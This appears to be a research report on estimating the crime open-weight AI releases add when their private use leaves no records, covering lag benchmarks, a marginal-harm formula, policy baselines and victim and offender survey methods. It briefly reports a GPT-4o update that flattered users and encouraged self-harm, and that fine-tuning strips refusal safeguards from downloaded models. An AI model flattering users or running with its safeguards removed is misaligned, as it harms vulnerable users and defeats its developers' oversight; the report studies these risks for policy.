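# Estimating the harm that open-weight AI models add when their use cannot be observed

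## Open-weight models and why their misuse goes unseen

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own or rented computers. Companies in China, the United States and elsewhere release such models. People use them to write software, do research, translate and make pictures, and some use them to commit crimes. A government or company weighing a release would want to know how much crime people commit with these models, and how much of it would not have happened without them. There are no complete records to consult, because private use of a downloaded model generally leaves no record outside the user's own computer. Criminologists have long studied crime while seeing only some of the offences, so their methods are the obvious place to look for an estimate.

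### What a user downloads

A model that writes text or draws pictures is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training gradually adjusts these numbers until the model's output fits the examples in its training data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion of them. To run a model, a computer turns the user's request into numbers, combines these with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into words or pixels. The weights contain what the model learned in training, so anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model without any connection to the developer.

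Most of these models are not open source, though people often call them that. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, that most releases leave out the training data and the code that produced the model. Analysts for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The difference hardly matters for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

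A closed model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls. The user sends a request through a website, an app or a programming interface and gets back an answer.

### What each way of using a model leaves behind

A request to a closed model passes through the developer's systems, usually under an account with a payment method attached. The developer can store the request, scan it and connect it with others from the same person. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), this control lets developers check who their customers are, monitor for misuse and enforce rules on acceptable use. Once a user has the weights, the developer can do none of this, so it cannot detect a pattern of abuse or trace a particular case back to a source.

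Many users of open-weight models never download anything. The largest models take a lot of computing power and some expertise to run, so hosting companies, and often the developers themselves, sell access to copies on their own servers. For the customer this works much like a closed service, and the company can keep the same records. A user who wants more privacy but lacks the hardware can rent machines from a cloud provider and load the weights there. The provider then knows who is paying and for how many hours, but ordinarily does not see what the model writes.

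| Way of using the model | Who operates it | Records outside the user's hands | What the operator or supplier can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | The developer | Account, payment, requests and answers | Refuse, report, ban, change or withdraw the model |
| Open-weight model through a hosting company | The host | Account and payment; requests and answers if the host keeps them | Filter and ban, on its own servers only |
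| Open-weight model on rented machines | The user | Account, payment and machine time | End the rental |
| Open-weight model on the user's own computer | The user | Perhaps a record of the download | Nothing |

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, used one of the private routes itself. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. The tests included openly malicious hacking requests and sensitive biology questions, but neither Z.ai nor any hosting company could log them because they did not pass through those companies' services. CAISI warned that testing a hosted copy might give different results, especially for safeguards, the measures that make a model or service refuse, block or report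 harmful requests.

Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b is downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. This count does not show how many people use the model, because automated systems may download the same file repeatedly and one copy can serve many people. It also does not show what they use it for.

A closed developer's logs are also incomplete. A request to find a flaw in a piece of software looks much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or an attacker, and Tse and colleagues, who stress the advantages of central monitoring, grant that closed developers have only a narrow view of what customers do with a model. Still, a partial record is much better than none, and the difference distorts the public evidence. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, bases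 its statement that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks on security analyses by AI companies. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* likewise takes its examples of AI-run break-ins from two accounts by Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models. Anthropic could write those accounts because the intruders were using its service. If they had run a private copy of another model, no developer would have had anything to publish. A count of published cases will therefore overrepresent closed models, whichever models offenders prefer.

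### Why nobody can undo a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI cannot roll back. A company can make an open-weight model harder to find by no longer distributing it, but people can still use and share the copies they have. A developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later, but opening it is irreversible. Anyone estimating the harm from a release therefore cannot assume an end date, because people may still be misusing the model years after its developer has lost interest in it.

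Developers also cannot rely on their safeguards once a model has been downloaded. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. Others come from training the model to decline harmful requests, which a user can reverse with further training. Casper and colleagues report that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, and that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Few offenders need to do this themselves, because once one person publishes an altered copy, anyone can download it.

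In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits with no malicious purpose stated. CAISI treats such results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, since they come from prompting alone, without any tampering.

Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. This should hold up better than a trained refusal after the model is downloaded, and some experiments support this, with filtering markedly reducing what models know about biological weapons risks. Casper and colleagues also cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering did not work, and they leave open whether it can help with hacking, where attack and defence rely on the same knowledge.

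### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are months behind closed models, and their misuse would be a smaller worry if they were many years behind. The usual measure of this lag is the number of months between the release of the best open-weight model and the release of the earliest closed model that performed as well.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British counterpart of CAISI, estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones for experts. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. Models also had to attack simulated networks. One of these attacks, on a company,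 had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this second test as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI gives this comparison less weight because it used only a few networks. A stalled run also doesn't show whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

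CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on different tasks and also found that it matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. On a test of building exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, against 38 for the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and 41 for GPT-5.5. For hacking, CAISI's figures do not support the earlier claim in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that GLM-5.2 rivalled those two models as an agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks by itself.

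Newer estimates for hacking stay in the same range. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that the best open-weight model of the day, GLM-5.3, lagged by six to seven months. They cautioned that some scores rest on only a few tests. In December, AISI judged that the gap had broadly held. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well on three new simulated networks as a closed model from June. That is a lag of about five months, at a much higher level of ability than in the summer.

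The lag looks a little shorter on general ability. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months from January 2026, using an index that pools many tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, although the model had not changed. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next strong release, so a lag figure is hard to interpret without its date.

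All these numbers depend on the choice of test. An earlier forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, as one would expect if developers tune their models to tests they can see. CAISI's method, by contrast, overstates the lag for criminal use, because it switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. An offender using a closed service gets the model with those safeguards on, and for some purposes an older model that never refuses may be more useful than a newer one that does.

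### Four kinds of misuse

The lag matters more for some crimes than for others, and so does the difficulty of counting.

The role of open-weight models in causing harm is best documented for sexual imagery made without consent, whether of adults or children. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A lag of a few months doesn't matter here, because offenders can keep using a generator that already does what they want. The people depicted may never learn that the images exist.

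Fraud victims usually notice eventually that their money is gone, but they cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the messages, let alone which model. A company that runs a model as a service can put hidden marks in the model's output to identify it as machine-made. Tse and colleagues note that users of a downloaded model can run it without such marking, or remove any marking the developer built in.

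A model's ability matters most in computer intrusion, where the lag has also drawn the most attention, but price matters too. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised rates, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Some victims discover a break-in late or never. Others see what the intruder did to their systems, but that may not reveal what software was used to plan the attack.

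Unlike the other kinds of misuse, biological and chemical attacks are very rare and could be catastrophic. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. Open-weight models have no equivalent safeguards that last. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. People would almost certainly notice a large attack, but they might miss failed attempts and abandoned preparations.

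### The dark figure and a second unknown

Criminologists call offences that occur but appear in no official record the dark figure. An offence can go unrecorded because the victim does not know of it, because the victim tells nobody, or because the police do not record it. Misuse of AI can go uncounted even when the offence is recorded. A fraud can be in the police files and still be missing from any count of AI crime because nobody recorded, or could have known, what tool the offender used. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and intimate imagery is well documented, but systematic data on how common and how severe these misuses are remain limited.

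Suppose investigators overcame all this and established that offenders had carried out 1,000 frauds in a year with open-weight models. They would still not know how many of those frauds the releases had added. If 900 would have gone ahead anyway, with a closed model or with messages the offenders wrote themselves, the releases added 100, but if only 100 would have gone ahead, the releases added 900. Marginal harm is the harm that occurs with a release minus the harm that would have occurred without it, so estimating it requires knowing both what offenders did with the model and what they would have done had it never come out. Better records of use would not settle the second question.

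## Defining the harm a release adds

Suppose offenders commit 10,000 frauds in a country in one year, use open-weight models for half of them, and do one unit of harm with each fraud, such as £1,000 of losses. They have then done 5,000 units of harm with open-weight models. The part of this harm that the releases added depends on how many of these 5,000 frauds would have happened anyway and how much harm those would have done, since an offender using another tool might have stolen a little less.

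### From acts to added harm

Five numbers are enough for a first calculation. N is the number of acts of one kind in a given place and period, whatever tools the offenders used. The tool share, w, is the fraction they carried out with open-weight models, and h is the average harm of one of those acts. The substitution rate, s, is the fraction of those acts that would have gone ahead anyway with another tool. Finally, r is the harm a substitute act would have done relative to the original, so r = 0.9 means that the offender would have done 90 per cent as much damage without the model. Together they give:

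Marginal harm = N × w × h × (1 − s × r)

In the example, N is 10,000, w is 0.5 and h is 1, which gives 5,000 frauds and 5,000 units of harm. If s is 0.8, 4,000 of those frauds would have happened anyway. If r is 0.9, they would have done 3,600 units of harm. The marginal harm is 5,000 minus 3,600, or 1,400 units.

Of these, 1,000 come from frauds that nobody would have committed without the models. The other 400 come from the 4,000 frauds that the models made slightly worse. An investigator who asks only whether each fraud would have happened without the models will miss the 400.

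A large tool share does not imply a large marginal harm. If every offender could have done the same damage with another tool, the releases added nothing, even if offenders used an open-weight model in every fraud. A tool used in only 14 per cent of the frauds would add the same 1,400 units if those offenders had no alternative. Marginal harm can also be negative, because offenders may choose an open-weight model that is free or private when another tool would have done more damage. With s at 0.8, marginal harm drops below zero once r passes 1.25.

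### The same fraction in epidemiology

Epidemiologists call this kind of quantity the attributable fraction among the exposed. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 people exposed to a chemical fall ill, against 8 in every 1,000 otherwise similar people who were not exposed. The relative risk is 10 divided by 8, or 1.25. The attributable fraction is the relative risk minus one, divided by the relative risk, or 0.2. A fifth of the illness among exposed people is in excess of what they would have had without the chemical.

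In the fraud example, 1 − s is also 0.2 and has the same role. Including r raises the fraction to 0.28 because r accounts for the extra damage in frauds that would have happened anyway. Multiplying 0.28 by the tool share gives 0.14, the share of all fraud harm that the releases added, which epidemiologists call the population attributable fraction.

Studies of added harm usually have a comparison group, but there is no obvious one for open-weight models. Anyone can download a model after its release, and the offenders who do differ from those who don't. They may be more skilled, or more worried about getting caught. Comparing the two groups would mix the effect of the model with the effect of these differences.

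The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a related quantity for single cases, the probability of necessity. It is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a certain cause, given that both happened. For a fraud committed with an open-weight model, it is the probability that the fraud would not have happened without the model, which on average is 1 − s. Nobody can tell from that average which 1,000 of the 5,000 frauds the releases added.

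Comparing rates gives the probability of necessity only if the groups are comparable and the cause never prevents the outcome. If the chemical could protect some people while making others ill, the illness figures above would fit any probability of necessity from 0.2 to 1. Similarly, an offender might rely on a poor model and fail at a fraud that would have succeeded with a handwritten letter. That failure would not appear among the completed frauds, so the 1,400 units would overstate the increase in total harm.

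### What the formula leaves out

If open-weight models matter most for the worst crimes, a plain count of acts will understate the harm they add. Suppose that the 1,000 frauds with no substitute do 3 units of harm each, and the other 4,000 do half a unit each. The average is still 1 and s is still 0.8, so the formula gives 1,400 as before. The true figure is 3,200, with 3,000 units from the frauds that would not otherwise have happened and 200 from the rest. An analyst can correct for this by weighting s by harm, so that it measures the fraction of the harm, rather than of the acts, that had a substitute. In this example the weighted s is 0.4.

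The formula also assumes that a release does not affect crimes committed with other tools, which may be wrong if rival developers respond to the release. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for instance, allowed it to reduce its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The conditions included that overall risk must not meaningfully rise and that OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than the other developer's. If an open-weight release did lead the developer of a closed model to relax its safeguards, any extra frauds would be committed with the closed model, so the tool share would exclude them.

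Everything above concerns gross harm, the harm a release adds before the harm it prevents is subtracted. Defenders use open-weight models too, for example to find and repair flaws in their own software. If they prevented 600 units of harm that they could not have prevented otherwise, the net harm in the example would be 800 units. Estimating how much they could not have prevented otherwise raises the same difficulty as estimating s, because defenders can also switch to closed models.

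For hacking, it is disputed even whether a release increases or reduces harm overall. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), in which an AI company explains its release policy, calls the effect on security uncertain because the same model could help defenders fix flaws early and help attackers exploit many unrepaired systems at once. Revell's *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disputes the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, as do the companies that release open ones. A gross estimate at least separates this dispute from the question of how much crime the release made possible.

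### Added compared with what?

The value of s depends on which tools one assumes would remain without the release. The table shows how much this assumption can matter, using invented values of s. Throughout, r is 0.9 and offenders committed all 5,000 frauds with one newly released model.

| What is missing from the imagined world | What offenders could still use | s | Marginal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
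| This one model | Other open-weight models, closed models, older methods | 0.95 | 725 |
| All open-weight models | Closed models, older methods | 0.80 | 1,400 |
| All generative AI | Older methods | 0.50 | 2,750 |

All three figures describe the same 5,000 frauds, so researchers who agree on the facts could still produce estimates that differ by a factor of nearly four if they use different baselines without stating them.

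Published assessments use different baselines. Thinking Machines Lab asked whether its Inkling models would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It ran its own tests, hired four outside organisations and trained the models further to bring out their most dangerous abilities, then concluded that a material increase was unlikely. This conclusion covers only one developer's models, and open-weight models as a whole could still add a great deal of risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes a world without language models as its baseline. It first estimates the risk in that world from historical rates, incident reports and expert review, then estimates what the models add.

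The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that openly releasing AI systems able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. It explicitly compares this with a world in which nobody releases such systems openly and closed models have high-quality safeguards against this use. If closed models had weak safeguards, the same release would add fewer deaths, because some attackers could have used a closed model instead.

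Open-weight models trail closed ones, so a release rarely adds an ability that closed models lack. Compared with that baseline, the harm it adds comes mainly from letting people use existing abilities without refusals, logs or bans. An analyst who compares only the release's test scores with those of the best closed model will usually see no increase.

The harm a release adds also depends on how soon an equally good model would have come out anyway. Suppose a competitor would have released one four months later. If every offender would then have used the competitor's model, the original release added only four months of harm, about 467 units at a rate of 1,400 a year. The marginal harm of one release could therefore be small even though people go on misusing the model for years. Open-weight models as a group have no such replacement, so the harm they add keeps accumulating.

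### The six steps of Kapoor and colleagues

The idea of judging open-weight models by the risk they add came into AI policy largely through a group of researchers centred on Stanford and Princeton. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, called marginal risk relative to closed models or older technology the critical question, and described the evidence on it as quite limited. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. Two months later Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for answering the question, which they adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats:

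1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given what already exists.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against any new risk, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

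These steps provide much of the information needed to use the formula. Identifying the threat defines what counts as one act, and describing the existing risks and defences is the starting point for estimating s and r. But someone can complete all six steps and conclude that the marginal risk is "low" or "considerable" without estimating how many crimes that means.

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. Six were incomplete, and four did not address the fourth step, the evidence that open models add to the risk. They concluded that these studies could not by themselves show an increase in risk, not that the studies were wrong. A summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) cites an MIT study as a cautionary example because it assessed the risks of open models without comparing them with closed models or a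 web search.

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two examples of their own and reached opposite results. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same tools. They also knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded with an open model, and they doubted that the developer of a closed model would reliably spot such misuse.

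They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images altered without the subject's consent. Users could train open image models to depict a particular person, and once somebody shared such a model, people with no expertise could use it on an ordinary computer. People had long made sexual images of this kind with Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Without open models, some makers would have had no practical substitute, which lowers s, and others would have made fewer or less convincing images, which lowers r.

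The verdict on software flaws was a judgement about early 2024, based on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools. Open-weight models can now build working exploits, so that assumption needs rechecking before anyone repeats the conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues expected to revise their assessments as models improved. In a reply to a reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they also explained that "marginal" refers to a comparison and does not mean the risk is small.

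They also noted that the framework covers only the kinds of misuse that somebody has already thought of, and that it does not weigh risks against benefits, so it is not enough by itself to decide whether a developer should release a model.

### How governments and companies have used the test

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, adopted the idea of marginal risk in its July 2024 report to the president on open-weight models. In the report's *Background* chapter, NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from each of three sources: comparable closed models, other technology such as search engines, and open-weight models that are already available.

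This test is demanding because an offender's possible substitutes include everything on all three lists. NTIA included existing open-weight models for a practical reason. A government cannot recall them, so a restriction would mostly affect future releases. NTIA also acknowledged that research on existing models reveals little about future ones, and that the evidence to justify a restriction might arrive only after the release. It called quantifying marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). In its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chapter, NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights. NTIA made this decision under uncertainty, with little evidence, so it does not establish that the marginal harm was small.

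AI companies chose different baselines. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members' practice in 2025. Anthropic compared its models with a fixed 2023 baseline before considering safeguards, while Microsoft compared its own with currently available tools, including open-weight models. Meta's framework went further. According to Williams and colleagues, a model met its "critical" threshold only if a specified catastrophe would not occur without that model. This amounts to requiring a probability of necessity of 1, so no model could meet the threshold if another would enable the same catastrophe.

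By 2026 the test was in wide use, but there was still little evidence to apply it to. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive checks for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones and lighter checks for those well below. They also note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of their proposed evaluation standards, and most met none. Casper and colleagues still describe the added risk relative to closed models as unclear.

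### Small increases and a moving baseline

OpenAI released gpt-oss after comparing it with models that people could already use. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that this approach depends on "a moving target". Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a long series of small increases can pass the test.

Suppose a rule allows any release that raises misuse by less than 10 per cent over its level just before the release. Ten releases that each raise misuse by 5 per cent would all pass, but together they would raise it by about 63 per cent, because the increases compound (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). If the limit applied to the total increase over the original level, the second release would exceed it, because two increases of 5 per cent compound to 10.25 per cent.

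The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say whether they are comparing a model with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. An online forum post, *Marginal risk is BS*, points out that a developer can make any increase look acceptable by dividing it into smaller steps. It also argues that one laboratory's reckless behaviour doesn't excuse another's. NTIA had similarly warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute one more.

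The arithmetic is right, but the 63 per cent assumes that nothing else changes between releases. If banks improve their fraud checks in the meantime, total misuse could rise more slowly or even fall. The 2023 level of fraud can't simply serve as a fixed baseline, because fraud also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with AI and would be different today even if nobody had released a model since. Measuring the combined effect of ten releases therefore requires an estimate of what today's fraud would be without any of them.

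Releases can add harm together even when each adds none on its own. Suppose two open-weight models are equally good for fraud and offenders use both. If only one had stayed closed, its users would have switched to the other and done the same damage, so the marginal harm of each release is zero. If both had stayed closed, offenders would have done 1,400 units less harm. Both results are correct, but the estimates for single releases sum to zero and so miss all 1,400 units.

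Courts have faced this problem in industrial disease cases. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, so a party can still be responsible when its marginal harm is zero.

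Real models are rarely perfect substitutes. Williams and colleagues note that offenders may not know that a more dangerous model exists, may find it hard to switch, or may gain from using two models together. Each of these would make the marginal harm of a single release greater than zero, by an amount that depends on offenders' actual alternatives. A developer deciding whether to release one model needs to know this marginal harm, because the decision cannot change what others have already released. A government setting a policy for all future releases needs an estimate of the harm they would add together.

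## Surveys of victims and offenders, and official reports

The formula for marginal harm begins with N, the number of acts of one kind, whatever tools the offenders used. Police records understate N because many victims never contact the police. Some governments therefore also run large surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime.

### What victims tell interviewers

For the US National Crime Victimization Survey and the Crime Survey for England and Wales, interviewers ask a sample of households about recent crimes, including ones the victims did not report. Statisticians then scale the answers up to the whole population. If 30,000 respondents represent a population of 48 million, each represents 1,600 people. If they describe 2,600 frauds in total, the estimate is 2,600 × 1,600, or about 4.2 million frauds.

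Interviewers also ask whether the victim told the police, which gives a reporting rate for each offence. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, US victims reported almost half of violent crimes in 2024. They reported 73 per cent of robberies and 69 per cent of aggravated assaults, but only 40 per cent of simple assaults and 24 per cent of rapes and sexual assaults. Dividing the number of reported crimes by the reporting rate gives an estimate of the total. At these rates, 1,000 reported robberies imply about 1,370 in total, while 1,000 reported rapes and sexual assaults imply about 4,170, so the dark figure of unreported crimes is more than three times the reported number.

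The gap is wider for fraud. In *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales* (2026), the Office for National Statistics estimated from survey data that people suffered 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025. Action Fraud, the national reporting service, recorded 299,046, about one for every fourteen in the survey. The periods don't match exactly, because the survey covered some crimes from as early as April 2023. Two industry bodies passed on another 927,000 reports from their members, but these counted as intelligence rather than recorded crimes.

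Victims' willingness to report can change, so multiplying Action Fraud's count by fourteen every year would not correct for under-reporting. The survey estimate for fraud rose by 31 per cent that year, while Action Fraud's count fell by 4 per cent. For computer misuse, which covers hacking and viruses, the survey estimate fell by 32 per cent and Action Fraud's count rose by 36 per cent. Anyone who had used Action Fraud's figures to judge the effect of a new AI model would have got the direction of both trends wrong. The two main American sources can also show different trends, and *When Crime Statistics Diverge* (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025) recommends considering both before concluding that crime has changed.

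The Office for National Statistics estimated that there were 4.5 million incidents of fraud in the year to June 2026, 11 per cent more than a year before. The survey provides no evidence on whether AI contributed to the increase. The growth came from bank and credit account fraud, and in the March 2025 data 90 per cent of victims of that type of fraud had no contact with the offender. Across all frauds the figure was 79 per cent. Someone who has only noticed a strange payment on a bank statement has no message or voice to judge, so adding a survey question about AI would be useless in most cases.

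The surveys also leave out many potential victims of AI misuse. The England and Wales survey covers people aged 16 and over in private households, so it excludes younger children, care-home residents and all businesses. A separate Home Office survey found that 27 per cent of businesses with employees had experienced fraud within a year. The household survey's response rate has fallen to 48 per cent in the year to March 2026, although the Office for National Statistics concluded that this had little effect on the quality of its crime estimates.

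### Asking people about their own offences

Offenders know what tool they used, but their victims usually don't. Criminologists have asked people about their own offending since the mid-twentieth century, often by giving teenagers anonymous questionnaires, and have found much more offending than police records show. These surveys work less well for serious crime, because few people in an ordinary sample commit it and those who do have the most reason to lie.

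In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner published a method, now called randomised response, that lets people answer truthfully without confessing. Suppose researchers want to know how many people have made a fake sexual image of someone else. Each respondent uses a spinner that the interviewer cannot see. It points to "I have done this" 70 per cent of the time and to "I have not done this" 30 per cent of the time. The respondent says only whether the selected statement is true or false. The interviewer does not know which statement was selected, so an answer of "true" is not an admission.

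Let π be the share of people who have done it, p the probability that the spinner picks the first statement, and λ the share who answer "true". Then:

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives Warner's estimator:

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If 340 of 1,000 people answer "true", λ is 0.34. With p at 0.7, the estimate is 0.04 / 0.4, or 10 per cent, and the researchers still don't know which respondents did it.

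This privacy greatly reduces precision. The standard error is √(λ(1 − λ)/n) / (2p − 1), where n is the number of respondents. Here the standard error is about 3.7 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 3 to 17 per cent. If everyone had answered a direct question honestly, the interval would have been about 8 to 12 per cent. Warner's method would need nearly 16,000 respondents to produce an interval that narrow.

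The method also depends on people following the instructions when they are nervous. If one respondent in twenty answers "false" to be safe, whatever the spinner shows, the share of "true" answers (λ) falls to 0.323 and the estimate drops from 10 per cent to below 6.

A list experiment needs no spinner. Researchers randomly split the sample in half. One half gets a list of, say, four harmless activities, and the other gets the same list with the sensitive act added. Respondents say how many of the things on their list they have done, but not which. If the averages are 1.90 for the shorter list and 1.98 for the longer one, the difference of 0.08 suggests that 8 per cent of people have done the sensitive act. With 500 people in each half and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 1), the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the true figure could be zero. Respondents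 who have done everything on the longer list also reveal the sensitive act by answering "five", so researchers try to choose harmless activities that few people will have done all of.

Both techniques are too imprecise to measure rare acts. If one adult in 1,000 committed a fraud with an open-weight model last year, a survey of 10,000 people using Warner's method with the same spinner would have a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, more than ten times the true rate of 0.1%. The list experiment's standard error would be 2 points. Many of the offenders may also live abroad, where a survey in the victims' country won't reach them.

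The network scale-up method copes better with rare acts because it asks people about their acquaintances. Let T be the total population, y the number of offenders a respondent knows, and d the number of people that respondent knows altogether. Adding up y and d over all respondents gives:

Number of offenders = T × (sum of y) / (sum of d)

Few people can say how many others they know, so researchers estimate this number from groups of known size. In a country of 10 million people with 100,000 nurses, someone who knows three nurses probably knows about 3 / 100,000 × 10 million, or 300 people. In practice, researchers average over several such groups. If 1,000 respondents know 300 people each, they have 300,000 acquaintances in total, counting repeats. If they report 60 offenders among these, the rate is one in 5,000, which means 2,000 offenders in the country.

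The weakness is that people don't know everything their acquaintances do. If respondents are aware of only a quarter of the offenders among their acquaintances, an estimate of 2,000 means the true number is 8,000. The estimate will also be too low if offenders have fewer acquaintances than other people, and false rumours will make it too high.

### *Scale of Harm* in the Philippines

Researchers have used network scale-up to study online sexual exploitation of children in the Philippines, a crime that also involves private computers and few official records. Some adults there sexually abuse children to make images, videos or live broadcasts for paying customers online. The government made fewer than ten case referrals a year for this crime from 2010 to 2014, according to the International Justice Mission's *Findings of Scale of Harm Prevalence Study Released*. Referrals then began to rise,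 but researchers could not tell from them how many victims or offenders there were.

From May 2022 to June 2023, the International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking charity, worked with the Rights Lab at the University of Nottingham to measure how many children in the Philippines had been abused to create new sexual abuse material. The WeProtect Global Alliance's *Scale of Harm* describes a design that combined national household surveys, using network scale-up, with analysis of existing datasets. The International Justice Mission's *Scale of Harm* (2023) estimated that nearly half a million Filipino children, about one in 100, had been abused in this way.

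Even a large error would leave this estimate far above anything the early referrals suggested. The exact figure is less certain because it depends on what people notice or suspect about other households. If respondents knew of only half the cases among their acquaintances and nobody corrected for this, the true number would be twice the estimate. If a third of their reports were mistaken, it would be a third lower than the estimate. Local figures are harder to get because the traditional method often needs a separate survey for each area. Nyarko-Agyei, Moser and colleagues (2024) worked on extending the estimates to that level in *CSEM trafficking prevalence in Philippine municipalities*.

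The method would be much less reliable for AI imagery. The abuse in the Philippine study involves a child and an adult in the same place, so a relative or neighbour may notice it. Someone who generates images alone on a laptop gives acquaintances very little to notice. The analyst must multiply the survey's result by 100 if acquaintances know about one such offender in 100, and by 1,000 if they know about one in 1,000. The survey itself would not provide a way to tell which multiplier is right.

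### Surveys on sexual deepfakes

Teenagers may be an exception, because they often hear about what their classmates have done. The Star's *More than 1 in 10 US students say they know of peers* (2024) reports on a survey of students by Thorn, an American child-protection charity. At least one student in nine, and perhaps one in five, knew of classmates who had used AI to make nude images of people without their consent. The higher figure counts everyone except the about 80 per cent who said they knew of nobody.

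Many students may have heard about the same maker, so these answers do not mean that one student in nine makes such images. In a school of 900, a single maker whom 100 students had heard about could produce this result. To estimate the number of makers, a network scale-up survey would ask how many makers each student knows and how many people each student knows in total. It would also have to allow for gossip that spreads well beyond the maker's own friends.

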